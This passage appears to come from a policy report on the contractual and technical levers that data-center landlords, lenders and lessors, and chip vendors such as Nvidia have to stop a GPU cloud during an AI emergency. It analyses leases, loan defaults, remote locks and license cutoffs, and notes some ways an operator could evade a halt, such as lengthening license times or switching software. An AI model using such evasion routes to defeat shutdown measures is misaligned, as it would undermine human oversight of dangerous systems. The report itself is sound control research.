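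Equinix could instead rely on the safety rule, with its one-hour deadline, which covers any situation that "causes a threat to safety". That wording might cover a dangerous AI, but a court could easily limit it to physical hazards on the site, because the contract's example is a risk of fire and the rest of the clause is about equipment that interferes with the building.

Digital Realty's policy has no general ban on threats to the public. The CoreWeave lease allows the operation of computers and general data-center use, so a tenant running an AI model is using the space as intended. The lease forbids damage to the building and interference with radio and telephone signals, but a model that endangers people elsewhere does neither.

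| Situation | Equinix | Digital Realty | CoreWeave's landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI on the tenant's servers is attacking other computers | May suspend | May suspend | Can give notice of a breach if the use is illegal, then must allow time to fix it |
| The tenant may have a dangerous model that has done nothing yet | May investigate, with an arguable right to suspend | May investigate if it suspects a violation | No clear ground |
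| The emergency is elsewhere, and officials ask landlords to stop all AI | No clear ground | No clear ground | No clear ground |
| The tenant defies a binding order to stop | May suspend | May suspend | Can give notice of a breach, then must allow time to fix it |

The third situation matters most for a halt covering many small operators, since most of them would have done nothing wrong. A landlord that stopped them all at an official's informal request would break most of its contracts.

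CoreWeave's lease requires it to comply with applicable laws in using the building, and defines those laws to include government orders and directives. If a government addresses a binding order to the landlord rather than the tenant, Equinix's terms excuse failures caused by "any law, order, regulation or other action" of a government authority, provided the event was beyond Equinix's reasonable control. Equinix would also owe no credits for the outage. An informal request might count as "other action", but an operator could reply that Equinix was free to refuse, so the outage was within its control.

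### Agreements that protect lenders

A landlord's dispute with its tenant can trap equipment that belongs to someone else. If the example operator fell behind on its payments, a landlord with Equinix's terms could refuse to let anyone remove the servers, including the lender's collateral and the lessor's GPUs.

Lenders often deal with this risk by asking the landlord to sign a waiver, in which the landlord gives up any claim on the equipment and typically agrees to let the lender in to collect it. The lender may also get a warning before the landlord ends the contract and extra time to pay what the tenant owes. CoreWeave's landlord gave up its claims on CoreWeave's property in the lease and agreed to sign a separate waiver on the same day. As a customer, Microsoft has similar protection through its right to step into Nscale's Texas lease.

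These agreements can hinder a halt because they commit the landlord to keeping the site available. A landlord that must warn a lender and wait for it to cover missed rent will take longer to shut out a tenant. If the lender pays, the landlord no longer has grounds to act.

Lenders may demand more of these protections as they finance riskier tenants. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns* reports that some neoclouds sign 15-year leases while their customers commit for between a few hours and several years. Guarantees also help landlords get paid. TheEnergyMag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade* (2026) reports that a CoreWeave subsidiary took over lease obligations at two of Applied Digital's other data centers in March 2026. The subsidiary's parent supported the deal with a $50 million letter of credit and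 guarantees that take effect under certain conditions.

The landlord may have a lender and a landlord of its own. The Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui had a mortgage on the CoreWeave property, and an affiliate of Applied Digital owned the land. The lease calls for both to sign non-disturbance agreements, which require any new owner who takes over the building to leave CoreWeave in place as long as it is not in default. Equinix's customers have weaker protection, because their licenses are subordinate to any lease under which Equinix occupies the building.

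### Whinstone and Rhodium

A dispute in Texas shows what can happen when a landlord cuts off a tenant. Rhodium mined Bitcoin in two buildings at Whinstone's site in Rockdale. Under contracts signed in 2020, Whinstone supplied power, some of it at a fixed price for ten years, and Rhodium invested about $150 million in the site. Riot Platforms, a competing Bitcoin miner, bought Whinstone in May 2021. A ruling by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, *Interim Order on Phase 1 of Motion to Assume Executory Contracts* (2024), describes most of what followed.

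Whinstone sent Rhodium three notices of default between May 2022 and April 2023, accusing it of failing to pay fees and a share of its revenue, spilling cooling fluid and ignoring safety rules. In the last notice, Whinstone demanded $13,582,106.10. Rhodium disputed the claims but paid about $3 million toward them. Whinstone sued in May 2023, eventually seeking more than $26 million, according to the Riot filing reproduced in CapEdge's *Legacy Hosting Customer Disputes*. In September the trial court sent the case to arbitration.

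Whinstone asked a higher court to reverse that decision and lost. On the next business day, November 27, 2023, it declared its main contracts with Rhodium over and turned off the power. Bitcoin Magazine's *Texas Bitcoin Mining Operation Shut Down By Host’s Armed Security* (2023) reported that Whinstone's security guards removed Rhodium's employees from the 125-megawatt operation. According to Rhodium Enterprises, the guards were armed and locked the premises. Whinstone did not wait for a court's permission to shut down the operation, which used about 42 times as much power as the example operator would.

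Rhodium went to a state court, where Judge Youngblood held a hearing on December 5 and ordered Whinstone to turn the power back on. In January 2024, while that order was still in force, Whinstone again cut power to one of the buildings after a cooling-fluid spill. An emergency arbitrator heard two days of evidence and ordered Whinstone to restore power and access.

An appeals court threw out the judge's order in March because the order did not describe the forbidden acts in enough detail. The ruling did not settle whether Whinstone had been right to cut the power. The arbitrator then confirmed that the order would stay in force until at least June, when the appeals court's decision would take effect. In April, Whinstone sent a second termination notice with a much longer list of complaints.

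The bankruptcy court rejected both notices on December 16, 2024, more than a year after the first shutdown. It found that Rhodium had underpaid by less than $200,000, not $13.6 million, and that an earlier overpayment of $1.5 million covered the shortfall. Whinstone had calculated its share as if Rhodium's companies owned all the mining businesses, when outside investors owned part of them. A notice that demanded the wrong amount could not end the contracts. The spills were not serious enough to end them either, partly because Rhodium had paid for the cleanup. Whinstone's own operations manager had written that it was unreasonable to stop production every time fluid spilled.

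Unpaid money is one of the easiest kinds of default to check, but Whinstone's claim was still wrong by a factor of more than 60. A landlord that cut off a tenant for running a dangerous AI would have a much harder claim to prove, probably with evidence from someone else. Even a wrongful shutdown can last until a judge intervenes, though, which might be long enough to end an emergency of a few days. Judges can also consider the public interest before ordering a landlord to restore power, so they might be less sympathetic to an operator accused of endangering the public than they were to Rhodium.

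The shutdown was expensive for both companies. Rhodium filed for bankruptcy in August 2024 with about $2.49 million in cash and other liquid funds, according to ElevenFlo. It blamed the power cut, about $67 million in unpaid energy credits, legal costs and trouble at its other mine, in Temple, Texas. It later sold the Temple mine for $40 million, according to TheEnergyMag's *Rhodium Sold Temple Bitcoin Mine for $40M; co-CEO Departs* (2024). In February 2025 it sued Riot and Whinstone, alleging more than $300 million in damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankrupt Rhodium Hits Bitcoin Miner Riot With $300 Million Suit* (2025). The two sides later settled, and the settlement became central to Rhodium's liquidation plan.

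Rhodium also alleged that Riot had taken the electricity for its own mining. Some landlords of neoclouds could have a similar incentive. WhiteFiber, for instance, houses Nscale's machines in North Carolina and also runs its own GPU cloud, so if it had the authority to stop Nscale in an emergency, it could use that authority against a competitor.

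## What hardware lessors and lenders can seize

After a default, hardware lessors and lenders can take servers from a neocloud or disable them in place. In the example cluster, the lessor and the lender each have rights to 128 servers. In the United States, these powers come mainly from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every state has enacted with small changes.

### True leases and disguised loans

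After a default, a lessor takes back its own property and can rent it to someone else. A lender takes the borrower's property, so it normally has to sell the chips, keep what it is owed and hand over any surplus.

Some contracts called leases are loans in disguise. Under section 1-203 of the UCC, a lease counts as a loan if the operator cannot cancel it and at least one of the following is true:

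- The lease lasts at least as long as the chips' remaining economic life.
- The operator must either renew for the rest of that life or buy the chips.
- The operator may renew for the rest of that life at little or no extra cost.
- The operator may buy the chips for little or nothing.

If none of these applies, a court looks at the facts as a whole. A three-year lease with an option to buy the chips at their market price is probably a true lease, while one with a $1 purchase option is a loan.

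The economic-life test is hard to apply to GPUs because estimates of how long they last differ. CoreWeave spreads their cost over six years and Nebius over four, and Wing VC reports that some skeptical investors put their life at two or three. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a special-purpose company that buys Nvidia GPUs for Colossus 2, a cluster used by the AI developer xAI, and leases them to xAI for five years. That could be a true lease if a court expected the chips to last six years, but it would be a loan if the court expected four and xAI could not cancel. The court would use the life expected when the parties signed, so a later fall in the chips' value would not change the answer.

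The distinction matters most in bankruptcy, though a lessor's and a lender's powers also differ slightly in an emergency. Section 2A-525 lets a lessor take its equipment after missed rent, another default that substantially reduces the value of the lease, or any other default for which the lease allows repossession. A lender's rights begin at default, which the loan contract defines. The Arizona Legislature's *Secured party's right to take possession after default* also lets a lender make the borrower gather the equipment at a reasonably convenient place after a default. A lessor can demand this only if the lease provides for it.

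### How a $3.1 billion GPU loan works

Small neoclouds rarely publish their loan contracts, but CoreWeave has to file its largest ones with the US securities regulator. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) covers a $3.1 billion loan signed in May. According to Wing VC, GPU loans across the industry use the same structure as CoreWeave's first big one, from 2023, so the 2026 agreement is a reasonable guide to how smaller loans might work.

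The borrower is a special-purpose company that CoreWeave owns through a chain of holding companies. It must keep its own accounts and records, and at least one of its managers must be independent and acceptable to the lenders. These rules are meant to keep its property separate from CoreWeave's if CoreWeave fails. The loan covers about 71% of what the borrower spends on servers and their installation, plus fees. The servers are dedicated to two customer contracts, according to CoreWeave (2026).

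The collateral includes nearly everything the company has: its servers, customer contracts, rights to data-center space and bank accounts. The lenders also have a claim on the company's shares, so after a default they could take over the company without moving any servers.

CoreWeave guarantees this loan, so the lenders can also pursue CoreWeave itself. By contrast, CoreWeave described its $8.5 billion loan from March as "non-recourse", which generally means the lenders can collect only from the collateral. That collateral includes contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). The contracts are worth that much, more than twice the loan, only if the servers keep running.

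Customers' payments go into an account that the borrower normally controls. Under a "springing" control agreement, the lenders can take control later, typically by notifying the bank after a default. Until then, the borrower spends the money in a fixed order. Rent, power and other operating costs due within 60 days come first, followed by fees, interest and principal. The borrower then tops up a reserve covering three months of interest and one month of principal. CoreWeave's management fee comes near the end, and only what remains can go to the owners.

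The lenders therefore let the landlord and the power company be paid first. If a serious breach gives someone the right to end a customer contract, the borrower must lock up the cash left after paying its debts and filling the reserve. Locking up that cash would hurt CoreWeave but wouldn't cut power to the servers.

The borrower also makes continuing promises, called covenants. Its income after operating costs must be at least 1.35 times its debt payments, measured over three months. It must report a default within three business days, and the lenders' representatives may inspect the equipment after giving reasonable notice. None of these terms lets the lenders turn off a server while the loan is in good standing.

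### From a breach to a seizure

Most breaches do not let the lenders act at once. The owners can often fix a financial problem by putting in more cash (an equity cure).

| Event | Time before it can lead to a seizure |
|---|---|
| Missed interest | 3 business days, or longer if the owners add cash |
| Missed principal | 30 days in which the owners can add cash |
| Income below 1.35 times debt payments | Until 15 days after the financial statements are due, or about 75 days after the end of most quarters |
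| Breach of law that seriously harms the borrower | 30 days to fix it |
| Suspension of a customer contract or data-center lease | 90 days to replace it |
| Outright termination of a customer contract or data-center lease | None, once any time to fix the underlying breach has run out |
| The borrower's own bankruptcy filing | None under the contract, but bankruptcy law blocks most seizures |

Once an event of default exists, the lenders can accelerate the loan, which means demanding full repayment immediately. They can also tell U.S. Bank, which holds the claim on the collateral for all of them, to use its powers under the UCC. Outside bankruptcy, both steps require a request from lenders holding more than half of the loan. No lender may seize the servers on its own, and U.S. Bank can insist on protection against losses before it acts.

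A government that wanted such a vote would have to find out who owns the loan. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) calls it the first loan of its kind sold to a broad market of investors, who can trade their shares of it. Owners of more than $1.55 billion of the loan would have to agree, and they may not be the firms that lent the money in May. The government would not have this problem with a small operator that borrowed from one bank.

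Another obstacle is that the agreement allows these remedies after a default "caused by" the borrower or its subsidiaries. If the government ordered every AI cloud to stop, the borrower could argue that it did not cause the default.

### Whether an AI emergency is a default

An AI emergency is not one of the listed defaults that let a lender seize servers. If a lender seized them because officials asked it to shut down a borrower that was paying its debts and obeying the law, the lender would be liable for the damage. A lessor would face similar liability, because a lease normally promises the operator undisturbed use of the equipment as long as the operator pays.

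*Breach of law* might give lenders grounds to act against an operator that defies a binding order to stop. But under the CoreWeave agreement, a breach counts only if it could reasonably be expected to seriously harm the borrower's business, its ability to pay or the lenders' rights. Harm to the public counts only if it leads to one of those harms. The borrower then has 30 days to fix the breach.

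The agreement is stricter about sanctions. The borrower may not use loan money to support business with a sanctioned person in violation of sanctions, and it gets no time to fix a breach. If a government sanctioned one of the customers, the lenders could therefore act sooner, but they would still have to show that loan money was supporting business with that customer.

*Material adverse change* clauses cover serious harm to a borrower's finances or operations. In some loans, that harm is itself a default. The CoreWeave agreement has no such default, but the lenders can refuse to advance more money if the harm has occurred.

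*Refusing further draws* would stop the borrower from buying more servers with the loan but would not affect servers already running. CoreWeave could draw on the May loan only until September 30, 2026, so its lenders can no longer do this. A lender to an operator that is still building would have more influence.

*Suspended contracts* may be the best fit. The CoreWeave agreement covers the suspension of a customer contract or data-center lease "for any reason", so a government order suspending them could become a default if the borrower did not find replacements within 90 days, which would be hard if every AI cloud had stopped. But the order would have shut down the servers three months earlier, and the borrower could still argue that it had not caused the default.

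Small operators may have signed harsher terms. Some business loans let the lender demand repayment whenever it "deems itself insecure". Section 1-309 of the UCC allows this only if the lender honestly believes that the borrower has become less likely to pay, but the borrower has to prove that the lender lacked that belief. A lender worried only about public safety would not meet this test, but one that expected a long halt might well meet it. If the example operator's loan contains such a clause, an AI emergency could therefore give the lender a plausible reason to act within days.

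An operator could also default because it obeyed a halt. Suppose the example operator's special-purpose company borrowed $30 million for four years at 12% interest and repays it in equal monthly installments of about $790,000. Its 1,024 GPUs earn about $1.95 million a month, and rent, power and staff cost an assumed $600,000. Its income after operating costs is then about 1.7 times its debt payments. If customers stopped paying during the halt, about 13 days without revenue would push the three-month ratio below 1.35. Once the time for an equity cure had passed, the lender would have the right to seize the servers, which would already be off.

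### Taking the servers or making them unusable

Under section 9-609 of the UCC, a lender whose borrower has defaulted may take possession of the collateral or, "without removal, may render equipment unusable" (New York State Senate, *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*). Section 2A-525 gives lessors a similar choice. Lenders and lessors may act without going to court if they do not commit a "breach of the peace".

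The UCC does not define "breach of the peace". Courts generally find one when a creditor uses force or threats, breaks into locked premises, or continues after the debtor objects at the scene. NCS Credit's *Your UCC Filing Provides You with the Right of Repossession* describes a Michigan case in which a landlord changed the locks on its building and prepared to auction equipment inside. The tenant argued that this was a breach of the peace, but an appeals court disagreed, relying on the state's version of section 9-609.

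Unlike that landlord, who already controlled the building, a lender's crew at a data center would have to get past guards who work for someone else. If the guards refused, the crew would have to leave and the lender would have to seek a court order, unless the landlord had signed a waiver promising access. Even with access, the crew would need an accurate list of serial numbers to find the right 128 servers among 256. The loan would not give the lender the right to disconnect the lessor's servers, even by mistake.

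To halt an operator, disabling its servers would be better than removing them because it is faster and easier to undo. A crew could unplug the 128 servers in a few hours, but the operator's staff could plug them back in on their next visit. Removing the power supplies would keep the servers off for longer without damaging the chips. Disconnecting the cables between servers would stop a training run that needs all of them, but each server could still run a small model, so a court might not consider the servers "unusable".

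Lenders also have a financial reason to avoid removal. Wing VC cites estimates that a two- or three-year-old cluster sells for 50 to 70% of its original price if the buyer takes it over running, but perhaps 30 to 50% in a distressed sale if it has to be removed and sold in parts. The financed half of the example cluster cost $36 million to $41 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, removal would reduce its resale value from about $23 million to about $15 million.

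Seized chips can also be hard to resell. The credit news service 9fin reported on a planned GPU loan for an Indonesian data center whose users included Chinese companies that could not legally buy some of the chips. A lender that seized those chips could not sell them to those companies.

Most creditors prefer repossession to suing for the debt, because suing takes longer and costs more, according to LibreTexts' *Rights of Creditor on Default and Disposition after Repossession*. A GPU lender can also negotiate while the servers keep earning money, and it will often do so unless a government pays or orders it to act.

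### Whether a remote lock counts

Section 9-609 does not require a creditor to be physically present. A lender that could lock a server remotely would avoid the guards and any confrontation, so a breach of the peace would be less likely. Some American car lenders similarly fit devices that stop a car from starting after the buyer misses payments. Several states restrict this practice, for example by requiring a warning first.

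The simplest way to lock a GPU server remotely would be through the small controller that operators use to restart it. If the lender had an administrator's password, it could turn off the 128 servers and then change the operator's password. Locks built into the chips would be harder to bypass, but they depend on the vendor.

The lender would need the operator's permission in advance to access the controllers, preferably in the loan contract. A lender that accessed them without permission could violate computer-crime laws, even if the operator had defaulted. The right to disable equipment does not clearly include a right to enter the operator's network.

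A remote lock also raises problems that car lenders don't face. A server may hold the data of a customer that has paid in full. The lender has no claim on that data, and the customer might sue if it could not retrieve the data. The operator could also defeat a simple password lock by sending someone to reset the controller by hand.

Contracts could solve these problems. A lease or loan could require the operator to keep an account for the lender on every controller, and customer contracts could warn that the servers might be locked. The lender could then stop the servers quickly, but it would have to wait for a default unless the contract also let it use the lock in an AI emergency.

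### Freezing the money

A lender that can't reach the servers may still be able to freeze the operator's cash. After a default, it tells the bank to stop following the borrower's instructions, and the freeze could take effect within a day or two. The GPUs would keep running until somebody stopped powering or maintaining them.

Suppose the example operator's loan has CoreWeave's 30-day period for adding cash and its landlord uses Equinix's late-payment terms. The lender needs three days to decide and arrange the freeze.

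| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The special-purpose company misses a payment of principal |
| 30 | Its owners' time to add cash runs out |
| 33 | The lender freezes its bank accounts |
| 34 to 63 | The next data-center bill falls due and goes unpaid |
| 44 to 73 | The landlord's ten-day notice ends, and it may cut the power |

The whole process takes six to ten weeks, during which all 2,048 GPUs can keep running. Without the 30-day period, and with a bill due the next day, it could take about two weeks.

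Even then, the freeze might fail. The lender controls only the special-purpose company's accounts, and the operator still earns $1.95 million a month from the half of the cluster it leases. If each half costs $600,000 a month to run, that income could cover the $1.2 million for both. The operator might then miss its lease payments, which would put it in default on the lease too, but that would take more time. Customers could also pay in advance into a different account.

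Stopping maintenance would be slower still. McNulty gives a failure rate of about 9% a year for modern data-center GPUs. At that rate, about 15 of the example operator's 2,048 GPUs would fail in a month. Even if each failure disabled a different server and nobody repaired any, 241 of the 256 servers would still be working after a month.

Freezing cash is therefore a poor way to stop a cluster in an emergency, although the threat of it might persuade the operator to shut down. It would work best on an operator that was already in default and had very little money elsewhere.

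### The Bitcoin-mining defaults of 2022

Lenders have already dealt with a wave of defaults on loans backed by specialized computers. Bitcoin miners had borrowed heavily to buy mining machines, and in 2022 the price of Bitcoin fell by more than 60% while electricity became more expensive. NYDIG, a financial company that specializes in Bitcoin, was one of the main lenders. Cryptocurrency mining and the lending behind it had close links to neoclouds. CoreWeave started as a cryptocurrency miner, and according to Wing VC, Upper90 was lending to Crusoe against its equipment as early as 2019.

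In August 2022, Stronghold Digital Mining announced that it would hand over about 26,200 machines to its lender NYDIG in exchange for the cancellation of about $67 million of debt. Core Scientific, which had filed for bankruptcy, agreed in early 2023 to give NYDIG more than 27,000 machines to settle about $39 million of debt. Both borrowers negotiated the transfers with NYDIG, so it did not have to send crews to take machines from an operator who resisted.

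Two of Iris Energy's special-purpose companies owed NYDIG about $108 million. In November 2022, Iris told investors that the two companies' mining machines were earning about $2 million a month, while loan payments were about $7 million. After NYDIG declared a default, Iris itself stopped hosting the machines and unplugged them. The rest of the group kept mining because the loans were secured only on the two companies' property. By February 2023, Iris had arranged to buy new machines for its data centers.

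A lender can take ownership of machines without any lasting shutdown. Greenidge ran a mining site at a power plant in New York State. After defaulting, it transferred most of its machines to its lender, NYDIG, in January 2023 and agreed to host them with NYDIG as a customer.

Lenders can take control of tens of thousands of machines, but these deals took weeks or months and followed actual failures to pay. They also did little to reduce computing for long, because NYDIG wanted its machines to earn money again and Iris wanted to refill its empty space. After a repossession, a neocloud's landlord could likewise rent the power to another AI company.

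GPUs would probably be back in use even faster than mining machines were if demand for AI stayed high. Many mining machines were barely worth running in late 2022, whereas in mid-2026 customers were willing to pay in advance for GPU time. During an AI emergency, a government would need to control where seized chips went next, or they might just be put back to the same use in another building.

### Taking over a running cluster

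Some lenders plan to keep a cluster running after a default by using a step-in right, which lets them take over a contract or facility from the operator. According to McNulty, xAI's lenders have such a right under a $5 billion debt deal that Morgan Stanley arranged in June 2025. If xAI defaults, they can take over Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs outside Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money.

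In principle, lenders that took over Colossus could leave it off. They would have the right to decide who used it, which is much more than NYDIG had when Iris unplugged the mining machines. But they would get that right only after a default, as with repossession, and they would lose rental income every day Colossus stayed off.

Lenders that wanted to rent out Colossus would also need people who knew how to run it. McNulty argues that much of a cluster's value lies in its operations team, who know which racks overheat and which cooling equipment is unreliable. At a 9% annual failure rate, Colossus would lose about 50 GPUs a day. The lenders would have to keep xAI's staff or find replacements quickly. Shutting the cluster down would take a much smaller team with building access and administrator passwords.

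The Colossus 2 deal adds a special-purpose company between the lenders and the operator, xAI. This company owns the GPUs and leases them to xAI. It has about $7.5 billion from investors and $12.5 billion of debt, and its lenders include Apollo and Diameter. If xAI missed its rent, the company could take back the GPUs. The lenders might have to wait until the company missed its own debt payments, unless their contract let them act sooner.

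Newer loans give lenders even more reason to keep clusters available for rent. CoreWeave (2026) borrowed $2.6 billion in August for about five years, but the customer contracts behind the loan last about three years on average, so the lenders are relying on CoreWeave to find new customers for the same chips. They would lose little money from a short halt, but they would probably resist one that made customers doubt whether rented GPUs would be available when needed.

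## What chip and software vendors can disable

Nvidia can act against a neocloud without entering the building, and some of its licenses let it do so even if the neocloud has not defaulted. Once Nvidia ends a license, further use of the software is a breach of contract and probably copyright infringement, but the GPUs keep running until the operator complies, a court forces it to, or the software stops working without a valid license. Most of the software on a neocloud's servers does not check for a license.

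### What a neocloud needs from Nvidia

| What Nvidia supplies | What it does | If Nvidia withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Lets the operating system use the GPUs | Installed copies keep working |
| CUDA | Provides the tools and libraries that most AI programs use on Nvidia GPUs | Installed copies keep working |
| AI Enterprise | Bundles AI software with technical support | Support and updates end |
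| Virtual-GPU software | Lets several virtual machines share a GPU | The GPU slows almost to a stop after a grace period |
| Cluster management | Installs software, monitors hardware and schedules jobs | Staff may lose some of their tools |
| Updates | Fix bugs and security flaws | Unfixed flaws build up over months |
| Repairs | Replace failed GPUs | The cluster slowly shrinks |

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a separate computer, which lets a cloud divide one server among several customers. The example operator rents out whole servers, so it doesn't need virtual-GPU software.

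Losing a management tool is inconvenient but doesn't necessarily stop the GPUs. NMX Manager, for example, manages the links between GPUs in some of Nvidia's newer systems. When its 60-day trial license runs out, other programs can no longer send it commands, according to Nvidia's *Licensing* page for the product. An operator that schedules its jobs with SLURM or Kubernetes could keep working without Nvidia's scheduling software.

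Cutting off a cloud's use of CUDA is complicated because customers often bring their own copies, packaged with their programs. Nvidia would have to end those customers' licenses as well as the operator's, and it may not know who the customers are.

### What the licenses allow

Nvidia licenses AI Enterprise, virtual GPUs and networking software under one general agreement (Nvidia, 2026), with different rules for paid and free products. CUDA has its own license (Nvidia's *EULA*, 2026), and so does the driver. Some of these licenses can end even if the operator has done nothing wrong.

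| License | Grounds that don't require a breach | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| General agreement, paid products | Nvidia reasonably judges that it must end the license to comply with the law | Written and in advance, but with no minimum period |
| General agreement, free products | Any reason | 30 days |
| CUDA | Nvidia stops offering CUDA in a country, or decides that its continued use is not "commercially viable" | None specified |
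| Driver | Unclear | None specified |

Nvidia calls the driver license "revocable", but the only grounds it lists for ending the license are breaching the terms and taking part in a lawsuit against Nvidia over the driver. A court might not let Nvidia revoke it for any other reason.

The most useful of these grounds in an emergency is compliance with the law. If a government ordered Nvidia to stop licensing AI clouds, Nvidia could end its paid licenses without giving operators time to fix anything. An informal request might not be enough, though Nvidia could still end the free licenses, but only after 30 days.

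A breach gives Nvidia more options. Under the general agreement, an operator has 30 days to fix most breaches and five days to make an overdue payment. Nvidia may suspend the software as soon as a payment is late, even if the late payer is the reseller that sold the license. The agreement also requires customers to obey the law and follow Nvidia's Trustworthy AI terms, so an operator might be in breach if its customer was using a dangerous AI. The driver license ends automatically, without notice, if the operator breaks any of the license's terms.

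Some neoclouds may already be breaking these license terms. The driver license forbids "commercial hosting services" unless it expressly allows them, and renting out GPU servers sounds very much like commercial hosting. However, Nvidia (2026) has separate terms for AI products that let customers offer the software as a service on infrastructure they own or lease. Those terms also cover drivers, so an operator licensed under them is probably safe. Nvidia also sells GPUs to neoclouds knowing what they are for, so suddenly enforcing the hosting ban would look unreasonable. A small cloud that rents out GeForce gaming GPUs is in a weaker position, because the driver license plainly excludes data-center use of GeForce software.

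After any of these licenses ends, the operator must stop using the software and destroy its copies. Under the general agreement and the CUDA license, Nvidia can demand written confirmation that it has done so. If the operator keeps using the software, Nvidia can ask a court to order it to stop. The driver license normally sends disputes to arbitration but lets Nvidia go to court to protect its intellectual property. Even an urgent hearing could take days, and Nvidia would need a separate case for each operator that refused to stop.

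Under its license terms, Nvidia risks less than a landlord does if it wrongly cuts off an operator. The CUDA license caps Nvidia's total liability at $10 and the driver license caps it at $5, while the example operator would lose about $130,000 a day. A court might refuse to apply such low caps to harm that Nvidia caused deliberately.

### How virtual-GPU licenses run out

Virtual-GPU software is different because it enforces its own license. The process has five steps:

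1. The operator buys licenses and assigns them to a license server through Nvidia's licensing website.
2. The license server runs either in Nvidia's cloud or in the operator's own data center.
3. The operator copies a small file to each virtual machine. The file tells the machine where to find the license server, and Nvidia makes it valid for 12 years by default.
4. When the virtual machine starts, it borrows a license for a limited time. In a sample printout in Nvidia's *Licensing* guide for AI Enterprise, the license expires the next day.
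5. The machine renews the license while it runs and returns it when it shuts down.

A virtual machine that never gets a license runs at full speed for 20 minutes, then its computing performance falls to what Nvidia calls "an idle level". A machine that had a license but loses contact with Nvidia's cloud server keeps its full speed for seven days by default. In both cases, performance returns as soon as the machine gets a valid license. In an older version, unlicensed machines also slowed after 20 minutes, but CUDA stopped working after 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*.

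Nvidia alone manages the cloud license servers, so it could presumably stop renewing one operator's licenses. It would have much less control over a license server in the operator's data center, because that server has no connection to Nvidia. The operator installs a license file on it by hand, and each file is valid for three years from the download date.

| How the operator uses its GPUs | Time at full speed after Nvidia stops issuing licenses |
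|---|---|
| Virtual machine that starts after the cutoff, with a license server in Nvidia's cloud | 20 minutes |
| Virtual machine already running, with a license server in Nvidia's cloud | Up to about seven days |
| Virtual machine with a license server in the operator's data center | Until the license file expires, which could be three years |
| Whole server with the ordinary driver | No limit |

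This is the closest thing Nvidia has to a remote off switch. It needs no crew, damages nothing and is easy to reverse, but a week is too long for many emergencies. An operator can shorten how long its machines hold a license, as Nvidia (2025) recommends for machines that often lose power without shutting down properly. An operator trying to avoid a halt would lengthen it, or give each virtual machine a whole GPU so that it no longer needed virtual-GPU software.

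### Drivers that keep working offline

The ordinary Linux driver starts without checking a license server. The driver software's license mentions data collection only on Windows computers, and AI servers nearly always run Linux. If the example operator lost its license and its internet connection on the same day, its 2,048 GPUs could keep running any job whose data was already on site.

Nvidia could write an update that disables GPUs. The H100 checks that its firmware, the low-level software on the chip, carries Nvidia's digital signature, so no other company could easily do the same. But the operator decides when to install updates, and a careful operator tries a new driver on a few servers first and would soon notice that those servers had stopped. An update that hid its purpose might also break computer-crime laws.

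Withholding updates would usually be lawful, since Nvidia has no duty to provide driver updates unless it has separately promised them. It would also take effect slowly, because an unpatched cluster can run its existing models for years, though it becomes less secure and may not run the newest AI software.

### Open-source drivers and AMD chips

An operator that wanted to keep running lawfully after a license cutoff could replace only some of Nvidia's software. Nvidia has published the source code for the part of its driver that runs in the Linux kernel, under open-source licenses that don't let Nvidia withdraw the code from people who follow their terms. The operator would still need Nvidia's closed firmware and closed CUDA libraries. Nvidia lists as a known issue that users of the open-source version cannot turn off the firmware on the GPU's control processor.

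AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, offers a more complete alternative. Most of its AI software, ROCm, is open source, and Linux includes AMD's GPU driver. AMD could stop supporting a customer, but it could not easily revoke the right to use the code. The example operator can't run ROCm on its H100s, so it would have to buy AMD chips to switch. Its customers could switch much faster by renting AMD chips from another cloud.

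Programs written directly for CUDA need some conversion before they run on AMD chips, and tools called translation layers can do part of this automatically. Nvidia's online license terms have banned these tools since 2021, according to *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (Tom's Hardware, 2024). The ban may discourage large companies, but someone determined to evade a halt would probably ignore it.

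### What happened when Broadcom cut VMware's cloud partners

A vendor has already withdrawn its software from many small clouds at once, though for commercial reasons. VMware makes software that divides servers into virtual machines, and used to advertise a network of more than 4,000 cloud providers. Broadcom, a chip and software company, bought VMware in November 2023. In early 2024, Broadcom replaced VMware's program for those providers with one that required an invitation and payment for at least 3,500 processor cores. Smaller providers could continue to use the software by buying it through a larger provider.

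In July 2025, Broadcom announced that it would close that route too. Providers without an invitation to the next version of the program had about three and a half months, until the end of October, to make new deals. They could keep serving existing customers until their contracts with Broadcom ran out.

Cloud providers and customers responded with legal action. CISPE, a trade group for European cloud companies, asked an EU court in July 2025 to cancel the European Commission's approval of Broadcom's takeover of VMware. AT&T, a large VMware customer, sued in 2024 to keep its technical support, and the companies settled within a few months. In June 2025, a Dutch court ordered Broadcom to support a government agency for up to two years while it switched to other software.

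The main results were higher prices and hurried moves to other products, not a sudden shutdown. Broadcom let contracts run out instead of disabling installed software. When a license for VMware's server software expires, running virtual machines keep running, but staff can't restart them after switching them off. The process took many months even though Broadcom had a strong financial motive, direct contracts with many of the providers and no need to convince a judge that there was an emergency. The case suggests that a vendor can push thousands of small clouds off its products if it is willing to annoy them, but it offers little evidence about whether a vendor could stop them within a week.

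### Nvidia's monitoring software and location checks

Nvidia has publicly rejected any stronger control over its chips. On July 31, 2025, Chinese regulators summoned its executives over possible tracking features in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company published a denial in English and Chinese the following week. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", but Nvidia accepts software that customers choose to install and can control.

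In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for GPUs. An operator that installs it can see the power use, temperature, errors and workload of all its GPUs on a website that Nvidia hosts. The software only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings, so Nvidia can't use it to stop anything.

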